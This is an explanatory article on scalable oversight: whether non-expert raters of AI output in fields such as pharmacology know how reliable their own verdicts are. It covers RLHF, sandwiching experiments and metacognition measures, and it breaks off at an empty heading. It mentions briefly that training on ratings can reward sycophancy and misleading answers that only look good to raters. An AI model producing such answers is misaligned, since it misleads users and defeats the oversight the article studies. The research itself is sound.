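# Can non-expert overseers tell how well they judge AI work in specialist domains?

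## Why people are asked to judge AI work they could not do themselves

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) relies on raters, people who judge the quality or correctness of AI output. Developers use these judgements to train their systems and to find out how good they are. Raters often work outside the field they trained in, and as AI systems improve, a growing share of what raters see is work they could not have done themselves. These raters judge the work and also have some sense, stated or not, of how far to trust their own judgement. Psychologists call this monitoring of one's own knowledge and judgement metacognition. Research on how well it works when people judge AI output is new and draws on older work about expertise and confidence.

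### How ratings enter training and evaluation

The best-known training method built on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters prefer. The reward model scores each answer, and the gap between two scores determines the predicted probability that a rater picks one over the other. In the usual formula, equal scores mean 50% and a two-point lead means about 88%. The developers then adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the original model directly on the raters' choices. In their simplest form, both methods record only which answer won, so they treat a confident choice and a hunch the same.

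*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that all of this works only if people judge accurately. When raters cannot tell good work from bad, training rewards whatever looks good to them. The paper's examples are misleading information and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

Companies also use ratings to measure performance. Google uses contractors to rate the answers of its Gemini models. In a statement printed in Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* (December 2024), the company said that these ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but, taken together, help it measure how well its systems work. The Nation (2025) reported an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contracting firms.

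Developers buy a good deal of time from specialists, people trained in the field the work belongs to, but having them do all the rating would take much more. Mercor, a start-up that sells training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). OpenAI built HealthBench, a test of medical answers, with 262 physicians. It covers only 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 grading criteria, or roughly ten per conversation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

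Direct rating by specialists is slower still. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, then each scored 360 AI responses on eight factors. Each psychiatrist had to make 2,880 ratings to cover 360 responses, a number that a chatbot can produce in minutes.

Mathematics supplied a larger case in October 2026. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with results on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) recorded. The cause was one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which the other two depended. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math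 papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), and the average result took the computing equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, by the company's own account in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A journal referee can easily spend months on a single paper. (Three withdrawals in a day are a count of errors that somebody found by then, so they say little about how many the other 719 contain.)

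Mathematicians can check some proofs without relying on a human reader, an option most fields lack. OpenAI released many of the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. No such checker exists for a treatment plan or a legal opinion, so a person has to read it and judge it.

### Scalable oversight and the sandwiching design

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to give AI models reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after the models reach broadly human-level performance. The term also covers methods for doing this, such as having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, or having one model point out flaws in another's work. Jain and colleagues prefer "amplified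 oversight", because "scalable" can also mean spreading supervision over many inputs. The mathematics manuscripts posed both the problem of supervising highly capable models and the problem of covering many inputs.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a potential dependency trap, in which people most want AI help where expert judgement is unreliable or hard to get, yet need human judgement to know whether the help is any good. The same problem hinders research, because if a system outperforms everyone, nobody can tell whether a given method of supervising it worked.

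In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this, now known as sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model already does better than a typical person but worse than a specialist. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model. They may question it, prompt it in different ways and compare its answers, but they may not consult the specialists or anything the specialists have written. The specialists grade the result once the non-experts have finished. In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training would try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, and clinicians would then judge how well they had done.

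Bowman and colleagues describe the procedure as two nested loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep trying until they are convinced that the model performs well. Specialists then check whether the non-experts were right, and the outer loop starts again with an improved method. The hope is to find a method that works on the first attempt, so that people could use it on systems no specialist can grade.

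The inner loop therefore ends when the non-experts themselves are convinced. Bowman and colleagues ask participants both to perform reliably and to "build justified confidence" that they are doing so. Participants who are convinced too early stop too early, and although a specialist catches their mistakes in the experiment, those mistakes would go uncaught in the situation it is meant to represent.

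Researchers still use this design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses a user who may lack software development expertise as the non-expert, and measures success by how close the user's supervision comes to an expert's. In a talk titled *Scalable Oversight*, a Google DeepMind researcher describes a fact-checking version in which the human raters are weaker than an AI assistant and the assistant is weaker than professional fact-checkers. Some experiments replace the specialists with an answer key. Bowman and colleagues did this in their own first trial, using multiple-choice questions, and found that people chatting with a model did better than either the people or the model alone.

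### A biochemist rates an answer about a drug

An invented case shows what the rater's position is like. A biochemist, with years of laboratory work on enzymes and no clinical training, takes on a job rating AI answers in pharmacology. One question is about methotrexate, a drug for cancer and for rheumatoid arthritis: what does it do in the cell, and how should an adult with arthritis start taking it? The AI system produces this answer:

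> Methotrexate inhibits dihydrofolate reductase, the enzyme that regenerates tetrahydrofolate. Cells then run short of the folates they need to make thymidine and purines, the building blocks of DNA. Folinic acid bypasses the block because cells can use it without that enzyme. For rheumatoid arthritis, adults usually start at 7.5 mg once a week.

The biochemist can check the first three sentences from memory, and all three are right. But the biochemist has never prescribed anything and does not know what a normal dose of this drug is, so cannot judge the last sentence, which gives the dose as 7.5 mg a day. That amount is a standard starting dose for arthritis, but patients take it once a week, and people have died from taking it daily by mistake. A clinical pharmacologist would notice the error.

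Suppose the biochemist wrongly marks the answer as accurate. How bad this is depends on how confident they are. If they trust the chemistry but know they are guessing about the dose, they can check the drug's label, which takes a minute and settles the question. They can also leave the item unrated or escalate it to a specialist. If they feel sure of the whole answer, they do none of this and the wrong dose goes through. Their knowledge of pharmacology and their initial verdict are the same in both cases.

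Suppose a wrong verdict costs twenty times as much as a specialist's check, and the specialist is always right. A rater should then keep a verdict only if it is at least 95% likely to be right, and otherwise escalate to the specialist, because a 5% chance of error costs as much on average as the check. A biochemist who feels 97% sure will keep the verdict. If such verdicts are right only 70% of the time, each one kept costs, on average, six times what the check would have cost.

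OSnews' *Google's AI chatbot is trained by humans* quotes a Bloomberg report in which Google contract workers said they had to assess answers on subjects including medication doses without specific expertise, with deadlines as short as three minutes for some tasks. A rater could look up one dose in that time, but only if they suspected it needed checking.

The rules of the job can also discourage raters from acting on doubt. Google used to tell Gemini raters to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise for it, for example in coding or mathematics. According to Engadget, citing a TechCrunch report on internal guidance, the new instruction read "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that the field was not theirs. Google told Engadget that raters without the subject knowledge can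 still give useful feedback on things like formatting. That is true, but the instruction works only if raters can tell which parts they understand, and the biochemist can easily understand "7.5 mg once a day" without knowing whether it is true.

Researchers face a milder version of the same problem. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, raters could skip a sentence or choose "Can't confidently assess", though they were told to try to avoid both. Jain and colleagues counted "Can't confidently assess" as an incorrect rating. This is reasonable when every sentence needs a label, but it scores raters who admit doubt the same as raters who are confidently wrong.

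### Lay raters, neighbouring-field raters and specialists

The biochemist is a neighbouring-field rater, someone trained in a different field that shares concepts or methods with the field of the work. A lay rater has no relevant training and would have to take all four sentences of the methotrexate answer on trust. The clinical pharmacologist is the specialist and can check all four. These labels depend on the task as well as the person. For example, a professor of probability theory would be a neighbouring-field rater for one of the three withdrawn mathematics manuscripts, which dealt with Weil classes on abelian eightfolds, a topic in algebraic geometry.

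In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) accept crowdsourced ratings for simple image labelling or sorting text by sentiment, but argue that lay raters fail wherever the task needs domain knowledge. They suggest that a novice reading an AI response about a medical condition might judge it by its tone or length, while a clinician would check whether it gets the urgency right. The argument is plausible, but it comes from Forum AI, a company that builds automated judges from expert standards. The paper's controlled comparison is between those judges and ordinary AI models, and its case about lay raters rests on older research into expertise.

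Most experiments on people checking AI answers use lay raters, whom researchers can recruit quickly through online panels such as Prolific. Recchia and colleagues used Prolific to recruit the 192 participants in one study, and Jain and colleagues used the same panel. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of AI advice in areas such as finance and health, also used Prolific and acknowledges that its raters may have judged on a surface reading. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on when people rely on AI, found that about half of the studies it examined (11) acknowledged the limits of recruiting laypeople for tasks unrelated to their expertise.

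Researchers use non-experts partly for convenience, but also because sandwiching needs participants who lack the relevant knowledge, and people who have some of it undermine the design. Bowman and colleagues had five participants answer exam questions and excluded one from the results because that person scored 84% without help, while the others scored 57%. This was sound for their purpose, but it means that such experiments tend to screen out people with partial knowledge, the kind of people an AI company might well hire.

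Some published evaluations use raters from neighbouring fields, sometimes calling them experts. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), which presents an AI system that writes literature surveys, reports ratings by three "domain experts". An appendix discloses that all three work in AI and related areas, that they rated every topic, including nine outside computer science, and that they were not asked to verify every technical claim. Someone who reads only the main text could easily assume that specialists in each subject gave the ratings.

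Specialists can also disagree about the quality of AI work. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) had experts score AI-generated research plans for a lung-cancer problem, to see whether an added set of instructions improved them. Two experts scoring the same plan differed, on average, by more than the improvement the study was trying to detect. The intraclass correlation, a statistic that approaches 1 when raters agree, was negative, which means that scores for the same plan were no closer together than scores for different plans. The paper lists several possible reasons, including a poor rating form, too little training of the raters and real ambiguity in the plans. Whatever the reason, such scores would be a poor standard for checking anyone else's judgment. We can tell that the biochemist was wrong about methotrexate, and wrong to feel sure, because there is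 a trusted answer for the weekly dose, but there may be no such answer for the merits of a research plan.

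## How to measure whether raters know how good they are

An experimenter can measure how well a biochemist judges pharmacology answers by comparing the biochemist's verdicts with trusted answers and counting how many are right. The experimenter also has to question the biochemist to find out whether they know how well they judge. A single question about the whole batch, such as "What share of these answers do you think you judged correctly?", gives an overall self-assessment. Asking after every verdict how likely it is to be right gives a confidence rating for each item.

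### Overall self-assessment and item-by-item confidence

Suppose a biochemist says they judged 80% of the answers correctly, and the true figure is 65%. The estimate is 15 points too high, but it is hard to say what went wrong. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that a single rating of this kind cannot separate two faults. The biochemist may simply dislike giving themselves a low mark, which is a bias in how they report confidence. Or they may be unable to tell their good verdicts from their bad ones, which is a lack of what Fleming and Lau call metacognitive sensitivity. (The best-known research on the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves most, used one-off ratings like this.)

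An overall self-assessment also depends on which questions the rater imagines. A biochemist who imagines questions about enzymes will give a higher figure than one who imagines questions about dosing schedules. A company can still use such a self-assessment to decide whom to hire before anyone has rated anything. But the self-assessment cannot help with the methotrexate answer, because it does not show which verdicts need a second look.

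Asking raters how confident they are in each verdict can show whether they know how good they are, provided that the confidence scale has a clear meaning. Fleming and Lau note that a confidence rating of "4" means little outside the experiment it comes from, whereas anyone can check a stated probability of 70% against how often such verdicts turn out right. If raters have only two verdicts to choose from, such as "accurate" and "contains an error", the scale should run from 50% to 100%, because a rater who thinks their verdict is less than 50% likely to be right should switch to the other one.

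### Three meanings of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three things that researchers have called "overconfidence." Overestimation means thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes they got five quiz questions right when they got three. Overplacement means thinking you rank higher than you do, like a student who believes she came top of a class in which half the others beat her. Overprecision means being too sure that a belief is accurate. To test for it, researchers typically ask people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range they are 90% sure contains it. These ranges contain the right number less than half the time. By Moore and Healy's count, about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence looked at overestimation, 31% at overprecision and 5% at overplacement.

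The first two have simple formulas:

Overestimation = (score you expect for yourself) − (your actual score)

Overplacement = (score you expect for yourself − score you expect for another person) − (your actual score − the other person's actual score)

If a biochemist believes they got 80 verdicts right and a colleague got 75, but the true scores are 65 and 70, they have overestimated themselves by 15. They have also overplaced themselves by 10, because they believe they scored 5 more than the colleague but actually scored 5 fewer. A person is overprecise if their probability distribution over their own score is narrower than their knowledge justifies.

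People who overestimate their own performance often don't overplace themselves relative to others, and the reverse is also common. Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. On the hard quizzes, people thought they had got 1.50 questions right on average when they had got 0.71, yet they tended to place themselves too low compared with others. On the easy quizzes, they slightly underestimated their scores (8.64 against a true 8.86) and placed themselves too high. A neighbouring-field rater faced with hard material could easily follow the first pattern, sincerely saying that other raters are probably better while still trusting their own verdicts too much. A rater's modesty about their rank is therefore weak evidence that they can tell how good their verdicts are.

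Moore and Healy object that item-by-item confidence mixes overestimation with overprecision. Someone who is too sure of one answer is overestimating their performance on that item and is also too certain of a belief, and the data cannot separate the two. Moore and Healy recommend also asking people about their score over a set of items. This problem matters more for explaining why people are overconfident than for oversight, where the decision to keep a verdict or escalate it depends on the probability that the verdict is right.

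### Two raters who are equally overconfident

Now take two invented biochemists, A and B. Each rates 100 pharmacology answers as accurate or inaccurate, with 90% confidence in 50 of the verdicts and 70% confidence in the other 50. Each is right on 65. The simplest measure of their self-knowledge is bias:

Bias = mean confidence − accuracy

Both raters average 80% confidence and 65% accuracy, so both are overconfident by 15 points. They would also look identical on any overall self-assessment that matched their average confidence.

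They differ in how confident they are when they make mistakes. A is right on 33 of the 50 verdicts given at 90% confidence and 32 of the 50 given at 70%, so A's confidence barely helps predict which verdicts are right. B is right on 45 of the 90% verdicts, matching the stated confidence, but on only 20 of the 70% verdicts. That is worse than chance, which might happen if B kept approving answers with errors B couldn't see. B's lower confidence is still a good warning sign, because a specialist with time to check only the 50 less confident verdicts would find 30 of B's 35 mistakes, but only 18 of A's 35.

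Bias doesn't capture this difference because it compares only averages. Calibration is stricter, since it requires stated confidence to match the share of right verdicts at each confidence level. A rater who is underconfident on easy items and overconfident on hard ones can have zero bias and still be badly calibrated. Resolution is the ability to give higher confidence to right verdicts than to wrong ones. B has much better resolution than A, although neither is well calibrated.

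The meaning of "calibration" has changed over the years. *Inexpert calibration of comprehension* (Glenberg and Epstein, 1987) defines it as the degree of association between confidence and performance, which most researchers now call resolution. A reader who finds "poor calibration" in an older paper needs to check whether the experimenters measured resolution or calibration in the current sense.

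### The Brier score and its parts

Calibration and resolution both affect the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts. For a right-or-wrong verdict it is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = average of (f − c)²

Here f is the stated confidence as a fraction, and c is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A right verdict at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.81. Over 100 verdicts, rater A's total is 25.8, a score of 0.258, and rater B's is 21.0, a score of 0.210. The original version, in Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome (both rain and no rain), so it runs from 0 to 2 and its scores are twice as large for the same forecasts.

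Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by writing down something other than what they believed. The algebra shows why this one works. If a verdict has a true chance p of being right, a rater who states f can expect a score of

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part does not depend on what the rater says, and the second is smallest when f equals p. Brier wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". Moore and Healy paid participants using this kind of rule, so that honest estimates earned the most money.

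In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, found a way to split the score into three parts. Let a be the rater's overall accuracy. For each confidence level k, let nₖ be the number of verdicts at that level out of a total of N, fₖ the stated confidence, and aₖ the share that were right. Then:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability = (1/N) × sum of nₖ(fₖ − aₖ)²

Resolution = (1/N) × sum of nₖ(aₖ − a)²

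Uncertainty = a(1 − a)

The name "reliability" is confusing because a high value is bad. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, who call this part calibration, suggest that "miscalibration" would be a better name. For the two biochemists the parts are:

| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.0306 | 0.0450 |
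| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.0001 | 0.0625 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| Brier score | 0.2580 | 0.2100 |

B is worse calibrated than A, because B was right only 40% of the time when 70% confident, but B still has the better Brier score. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* offers a way to read these numbers as differences between the scores of three sets of forecasts. If somebody who knew B's record replaced every "70%" with "40%", B's score would fall from 0.210 to 0.165, and this drop of 0.045 is the reliability term. A forecaster who said "65%" every time would score 0.2275, and the difference between that and 0.165 is B's resolution. A would have scored better by saying "65%" every time, and correcting A's figures as we did B's brings the score only to 0.2274. An overseer can therefore correct B's calibration with a simple table of B's past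 accuracy at each confidence level, but cannot supply the resolution that A lacks.

The uncertainty term makes the Brier score awkward for comparing people of different skill. In weather forecasting, this term reflects how changeable the weather is, which the forecaster doesn't control. When people forecast whether their own verdicts are right, it reflects how often they are right. A specialist who is right 95% of the time and says "95%" on every item scores 0.0475, far better than B, with no ability to tell which verdicts are wrong. The score is therefore fair for deciding whose stated probabilities to use, but not for deciding who has more insight into their own mistakes.

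### The type-2 ROC curve and gamma

To measure resolution alone, researchers often use a curve that engineers developed for signal detection, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). Psychologists call a judgement about the world type 1 and a judgement about one's own verdict type 2. To draw a type-2 ROC curve, the experimenter picks a confidence level, counts everything at or above it as "high", and works out two rates:

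Type-2 hit rate = share of right verdicts given high confidence

Type-2 false-alarm rate = share of wrong verdicts given high confidence

Each choice of level gives one point on a graph, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical. The area under the line joining the points is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to being right, and 1 if every right verdict had higher confidence than every wrong one.

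Raters A and B used only two confidence levels, so each has a single point between the corners of the graph, and the area is ½ + (hit rate − false-alarm rate)/2. A gave high confidence to 33 of 65 right verdicts (a hit rate of 51%) and 17 of 35 wrong ones (a false-alarm rate of 49%), for an area of 0.51. B gave it to 45 of 65 right verdicts (69%) and 5 of 35 wrong ones (14%), for an area of 0.77. Both areas would be the same if the raters had said "60%" and "55%" instead of "90%" and "70%", because the area depends only on the order of the confidence levels and so does not measure calibration.

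Many psychologists use an older measure, the Goodman–Kruskal gamma. It pairs every right verdict with every wrong one. A pair is concordant (C) if the right verdict had the higher confidence and discordant (D) if the wrong one did.

Gamma = (C − D)/(C + D)

Gamma runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. B has 45 × 30 = 1,350 concordant pairs and 20 × 5 = 100 discordant ones, for a gamma of 0.86. A has 594 concordant pairs and 544 discordant ones, for a gamma of 0.04.

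B's gamma of 0.86 overstates B's self-knowledge, because the formula leaves out 825 of the 2,275 possible pairs, those in which both verdicts had the same confidence. In *New improved gamma*, Higham and Higham (2018) show the effect of leaving out ties with an invented memory test of 50 word pairs. Gamma is 0.904 when confidence is sorted into ten levels, 0.915 with five levels and 0.932 with two, although the person's self-knowledge has not changed. Two studies may therefore report different gammas only because their confidence scales have different numbers of levels. Higham and Higham recommend calculating gamma from the area under the ROC curve instead, as twice the area minus one, which gives 0.55 for B.

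### Why a measure must allow for task performance

It is harder to compare a neighbouring-field rater with a specialist, because the specialist will get more verdicts right. As people get better at a task, more resolution becomes possible. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of somebody who guesses between two options and is right half the time by luck. Nothing in that person's mind distinguishes the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones, so no amount of self-insight could give them good resolution.

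Signal detection theory describes how much. In the standard model, each answer that a rater reads produces some amount of internal evidence that it contains an error. Sound answers produce less on average and faulty answers more, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The rater says "error" when the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the centres of the two distributions, in units of their common standard deviation, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how well the rater can tell sound answers from faulty ones. It can be calculated from the ordinary hit rate (the share of faulty answers that the rater flags) and false-alarm rate (the share of sound answers flagged by mistake):

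d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. An ideal rater bases confidence on the same evidence, and feels surer the further it lies from the threshold. It follows that d′ and the position of the threshold fix the best type-2 curve the rater could achieve.

Accuracy has a large effect on the type-2 area. For a rater who leans towards neither verdict, accuracy of 65% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.77, and ideal use of the confidence scale would give a type-2 area of about 0.63. At 85% accuracy, d′ is about 2.07 and the ideal area is about 0.81. A neighbouring-field rater and a specialist could therefore differ by 0.18 on this measure even if both used the confidence scale ideally.

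Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, introduced a measure called meta-d′ to deal with this. It works backwards from the confidence ratings. The experimenter takes the type-2 curve that a person produced and asks what d′ an ideal rater would need in order to produce it. Because the answer is in the same units as d′, the two can be divided:

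Metacognitive efficiency = meta-d′/d′

A ratio of 1 means that the person's confidence reflects all the evidence behind their verdicts. A ratio of 0.7 means that it reflects only about 70% of that evidence.

Rater B shows how this can mislead. *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (2014), a later chapter by the same two researchers, describes an ideal observer with a d′ of 2, who gives high confidence to 59% of right verdicts and 14% of wrong ones. B does better, with 69% and 14%, which corresponds to a meta-d′ of about 2.4. But B's d′ is only 0.77, assuming B leans towards neither verdict. Taken literally, these figures mean that B knows three times as much about their own verdicts as about pharmacology. It is more likely that B could judge some questions in the batch and not others, whereas the model assumes that all items are about equally hard. Real batches of AI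 answers are nearly always mixed in this way, and the mixture is likely to be most extreme for neighbouring-field raters.

The 2014 chapter also describes a version of meta-d′ that is calculated separately for approvals and rejections. This could be valuable in oversight because a rater's confidence might be informative when they reject an answer, since they have found a specific problem, but nearly worthless when they approve one, since they only haven't found any. An overall figure would hide this difference, which matters because the harm comes from wrongly approved answers.

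Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large existing datasets. To check validity, Rahnev altered a few per cent of the trials, lowering confidence where people had been right and raising it where they had been wrong. All 17 measures fell, as they should. But the type-2 area, gamma and meta-d′ all rose steeply when the task became easier. For meta-d′, the average difference between the hardest and easiest conditions was about 2.5 standard deviations. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ removed nearly all of this difference, with a slight overcorrection of 0.18. Subtracting d′, which some researchers do instead, overcorrected by 0.58. No measure was best at everything, and Rahnev keeps the ratio as a reasonable default. The data all came from simple visual tasks, such as deciding whether a display held more Xs or Os, so applying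 the ratio to judgements about pharmacology is an extrapolation.

Guessing can also distort measures of resolution. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, examined six experiments in which students answered multiple-choice mathematics questions and rated their confidence. Students who did better also had better resolution, but this doesn't necessarily mean they were better at judging their own answers, because weaker students guess more and some guesses are right. A student who rightly reports low confidence in a guess loses resolution if the guess happens to be correct. Simulations showed that this alone lowers the measures for weak performers. In a further experiment, resolution and performance were correlated in a multiple-choice test but not when students had to write their own answers. Marking an AI answer as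 accurate or inaccurate is a multiple-choice question with two options, so half of all pure guesses succeed if sound and faulty answers are equally common. Lay raters in particular may therefore look less self-aware than they are.

### How many items, and how many mistakes

All of these measures are unstable when there is little data. With 100 answers, sampling error alone makes an accuracy of 65% uncertain by about nine points either way, so the 15 points of overconfidence in A and B could be anything from 6 to 24. With ten answers the margin is about 30 points, and the experimenter could not be sure there was any overconfidence.

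Splitting the answers into many confidence levels makes matters worse, because with only a few items at each level, accuracy varies between levels by chance, and that variation looks like resolution. A rater with 65% accuracy and no resolution who spread 100 verdicts evenly over ten levels would show a resolution term of about 0.02 on average, a third of B's. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that the split calculated from a sample overstates how good the forecasts could become after correction, and recommends better estimators.

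Rahnev recommends measuring metacognition with at least 100 trials per person, and ideally 400 for comparing individuals. When Rahnev split each person's trials in half and scored both halves, scores from samples of 50 trials correlated at only 0.42 on average, and those from samples of 100 at 0.86. Scores were much less stable from day to day. In a group of 70 people tested on six days, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ had a reliability of 0.42 even with 400 trials, where 1 would mean that each person got the same score every day. The ratio also becomes erratic when d′ is small, because d′ is its denominator. Rahnev suggests keeping d′ above 1, or accuracy above roughly 69%, a level that A and B do not reach.

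Judging 400 answers at three minutes each takes 20 hours. If that is too long, an experimenter may prefer to estimate metacognitive efficiency for a group of raters using *HMeta-d*, which fits everyone in one hierarchical model. Simply pooling all the verdicts is risky. If skilled raters are confident and unskilled raters are hesitant, the pooled data will show good resolution even if no rater can tell their own right verdicts from their wrong ones.

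Resolution also cannot be measured in someone who makes no mistakes, because there is nothing to compare the right verdicts with. If a rater is right on 95 of 100 answers, each of the five errors moves the type-2 false-alarm rate by 20 points. Gamma is undefined for people who always give the same confidence, because all their pairs are tied. Glenberg and Epstein dropped three of their 70 participants from every analysis, either for perfect scores or for choosing the maximum confidence every time. This is standard practice and hard to avoid, but a rater who is always certain is the most worrying kind for oversight, and a study that drops such people will make the group look safer than it is. Experimenters can still calculate bias and the Brier score for them, and should report both.

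### When specialists disagree

All of the formulas require knowing whether a verdict was right. But the reference answer is often a specialist's opinion, and some of those opinions are mistaken.

Mistakes in the reference answers usually make raters look worse than they are. Suppose that a random 10% of the reference answers used to mark rater B are wrong. Of the 50 verdicts that B gave with 90% confidence, 45 were right, so B was perfectly calibrated on them. Only about 41 will now seem right, which makes B look overconfident. B's overall measured overconfidence rises from 15 points to 18, and the measured type-2 area falls from 0.77 to 0.71.

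If the mistakes are not random, they can have the opposite effect. A rater and a specialist who learned the same outdated rule from the same textbook will agree, and the rater's confidence in the rule will count as well founded. This is a real possibility for raters from neighbouring fields, because they share some training with the specialists who mark them. Having more specialists with the same training check the answers would not reveal the shared mistake.

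At least two specialists should judge each item independently before any rater sees it. It is less clear what to do with items on which the specialists disagree. Many experimenters would drop them. The remaining items would have firmer answers, but they would probably also be easier, which would change raters' accuracy and with it most measures of resolution. The results would show how well raters can judge their own accuracy on clear cases, but oversight also requires them to do this on unclear ones.

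Experimenters can also keep the disputed items and ask raters what share of specialists would agree with a verdict, instead of how likely it is to be right. If three specialists in four call an answer sound, the best reply is 75%, and a rater who says 95% is overconfident even if the majority agrees with them. The Brier score still works if each specialist's opinion counts as a separate outcome, but even a perfect reply of 75% then scores 0.1875 instead of zero, so experimenters should subtract that unavoidable part before comparing raters. The drawback is that raters are now predicting opinion, so a rater who knows better than a mistaken majority of specialists will get a poor score.

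These methods don't work where specialists agree no more often than chance, as with the AI-written research plans for lung cancer, because their scores provide no standard for checking a rater's confidence. The experimenter can instead break the plan into smaller questions that have answers, such as whether a cited trial exists or whether the sample is large enough for the proposed test, and measure the rater's confidence in each answer. The result applies only to those questions, since a rater may know how reliable their arithmetic is without knowing how reliable their judgment of the whole plan is.

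## What expertise carries over to a neighbouring field

A biochemist who starts rating pharmacology answers can already solve biochemistry problems, tell good biochemistry from bad, and sense when they are likely to be wrong about it. Psychologists have tested how well each of these abilities carries over to other subjects, mostly in separate experiments and without AI output.

### Solving problems

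Early evidence that expertise is narrow came from chess. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) compared three players, ranging from a master to a novice. In a task devised by Adriaan de Groot, they looked at a position for five seconds and rebuilt it from memory. With positions from real games, the master replaced about 16 pieces and the novice about four. With pieces scattered at random, the master did no better than the others. The players also copied positions from a board in plain view. Their glances and pauses across the two tasks suggested that the master was recognising familiar groups of pieces, which random positions don't contain. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) cites an estimate that a master knows 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn.

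Later experimenters found that strong chess players keep a small advantage in remembering random positions. But most of a master's memory advantage comes from knowing chess, and would not help them remember a page of prescriptions.

More expertise seems to carry over when the problem is less self-contained. Voss, Tyler and Yengo (1983) asked people to imagine that they ran the Soviet Ministry of Agriculture and had to raise crop productivity, which had been low for several years. The participants were political scientists specialising in the Soviet Union, political scientists specialising in other areas such as Latin America, chemistry professors, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy. Schunn and Anderson (1999) describe the results in *The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning*.

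The political scientists from other areas were in the position of a rater from a neighbouring field. Like the Soviet specialists, they spent a long time working out what the problem was and then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists and students spent little time on this and proposed many concrete fixes. Only the Soviet specialists supported their solutions with long chains of argument. This makes sense because a long argument needs facts at every step. Someone who proposes paying farmers more, for example, has to know who sets the prices and what the farmers could buy with the money.

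The chemists did no better than the undergraduates, even though they solved hard problems for a living. Schunn and Anderson point out that the chemists may have had the same analytical skills as the political scientists but lacked the knowledge to apply them to Soviet farming. If so, a general skill can be useless to someone who knows too little about the subject.

Schunn and Anderson then ran an experiment with more closely related fields. They asked four psychologists who studied memory, six social and developmental psychologists, and 30 undergraduates to find out why people remember things better when they space out their practice. Participants tested two theories by designing experiments on a computer, which returned simulated results. The six outsiders had published nearly as many journal articles as the memory researchers (an average of 36 against 41), but hardly any on memory.

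The outsiders did about as well as the memory researchers on general research skills. All ten psychologists referred to the theories while designing their experiments, compared with 64% of the undergraduates with higher maths scores and 6% of the rest. None of the psychologists chose badly spaced values for a variable, which the undergraduates did about a third of the time.

The outsiders did no better than the undergraduates on skills that required knowledge of memory research. They often chose gaps between practice sessions that were much longer or shorter than the delay before the test, and so missed the cases where one of the theories made its important predictions. None of the four memory researchers did this, and all of them correctly concluded that the other theory was wrong. Far fewer of the outsiders reached that conclusion.

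With groups of only four and six, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in general skill. The finding that outsiders lacked specialised knowledge is less surprising and probably more reliable. If the same division holds for rating AI work, a biochemist will notice when a pharmacology answer relies on a badly controlled trial, but may not notice that the trial used a dose nobody prescribes.

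### Judging other people's work

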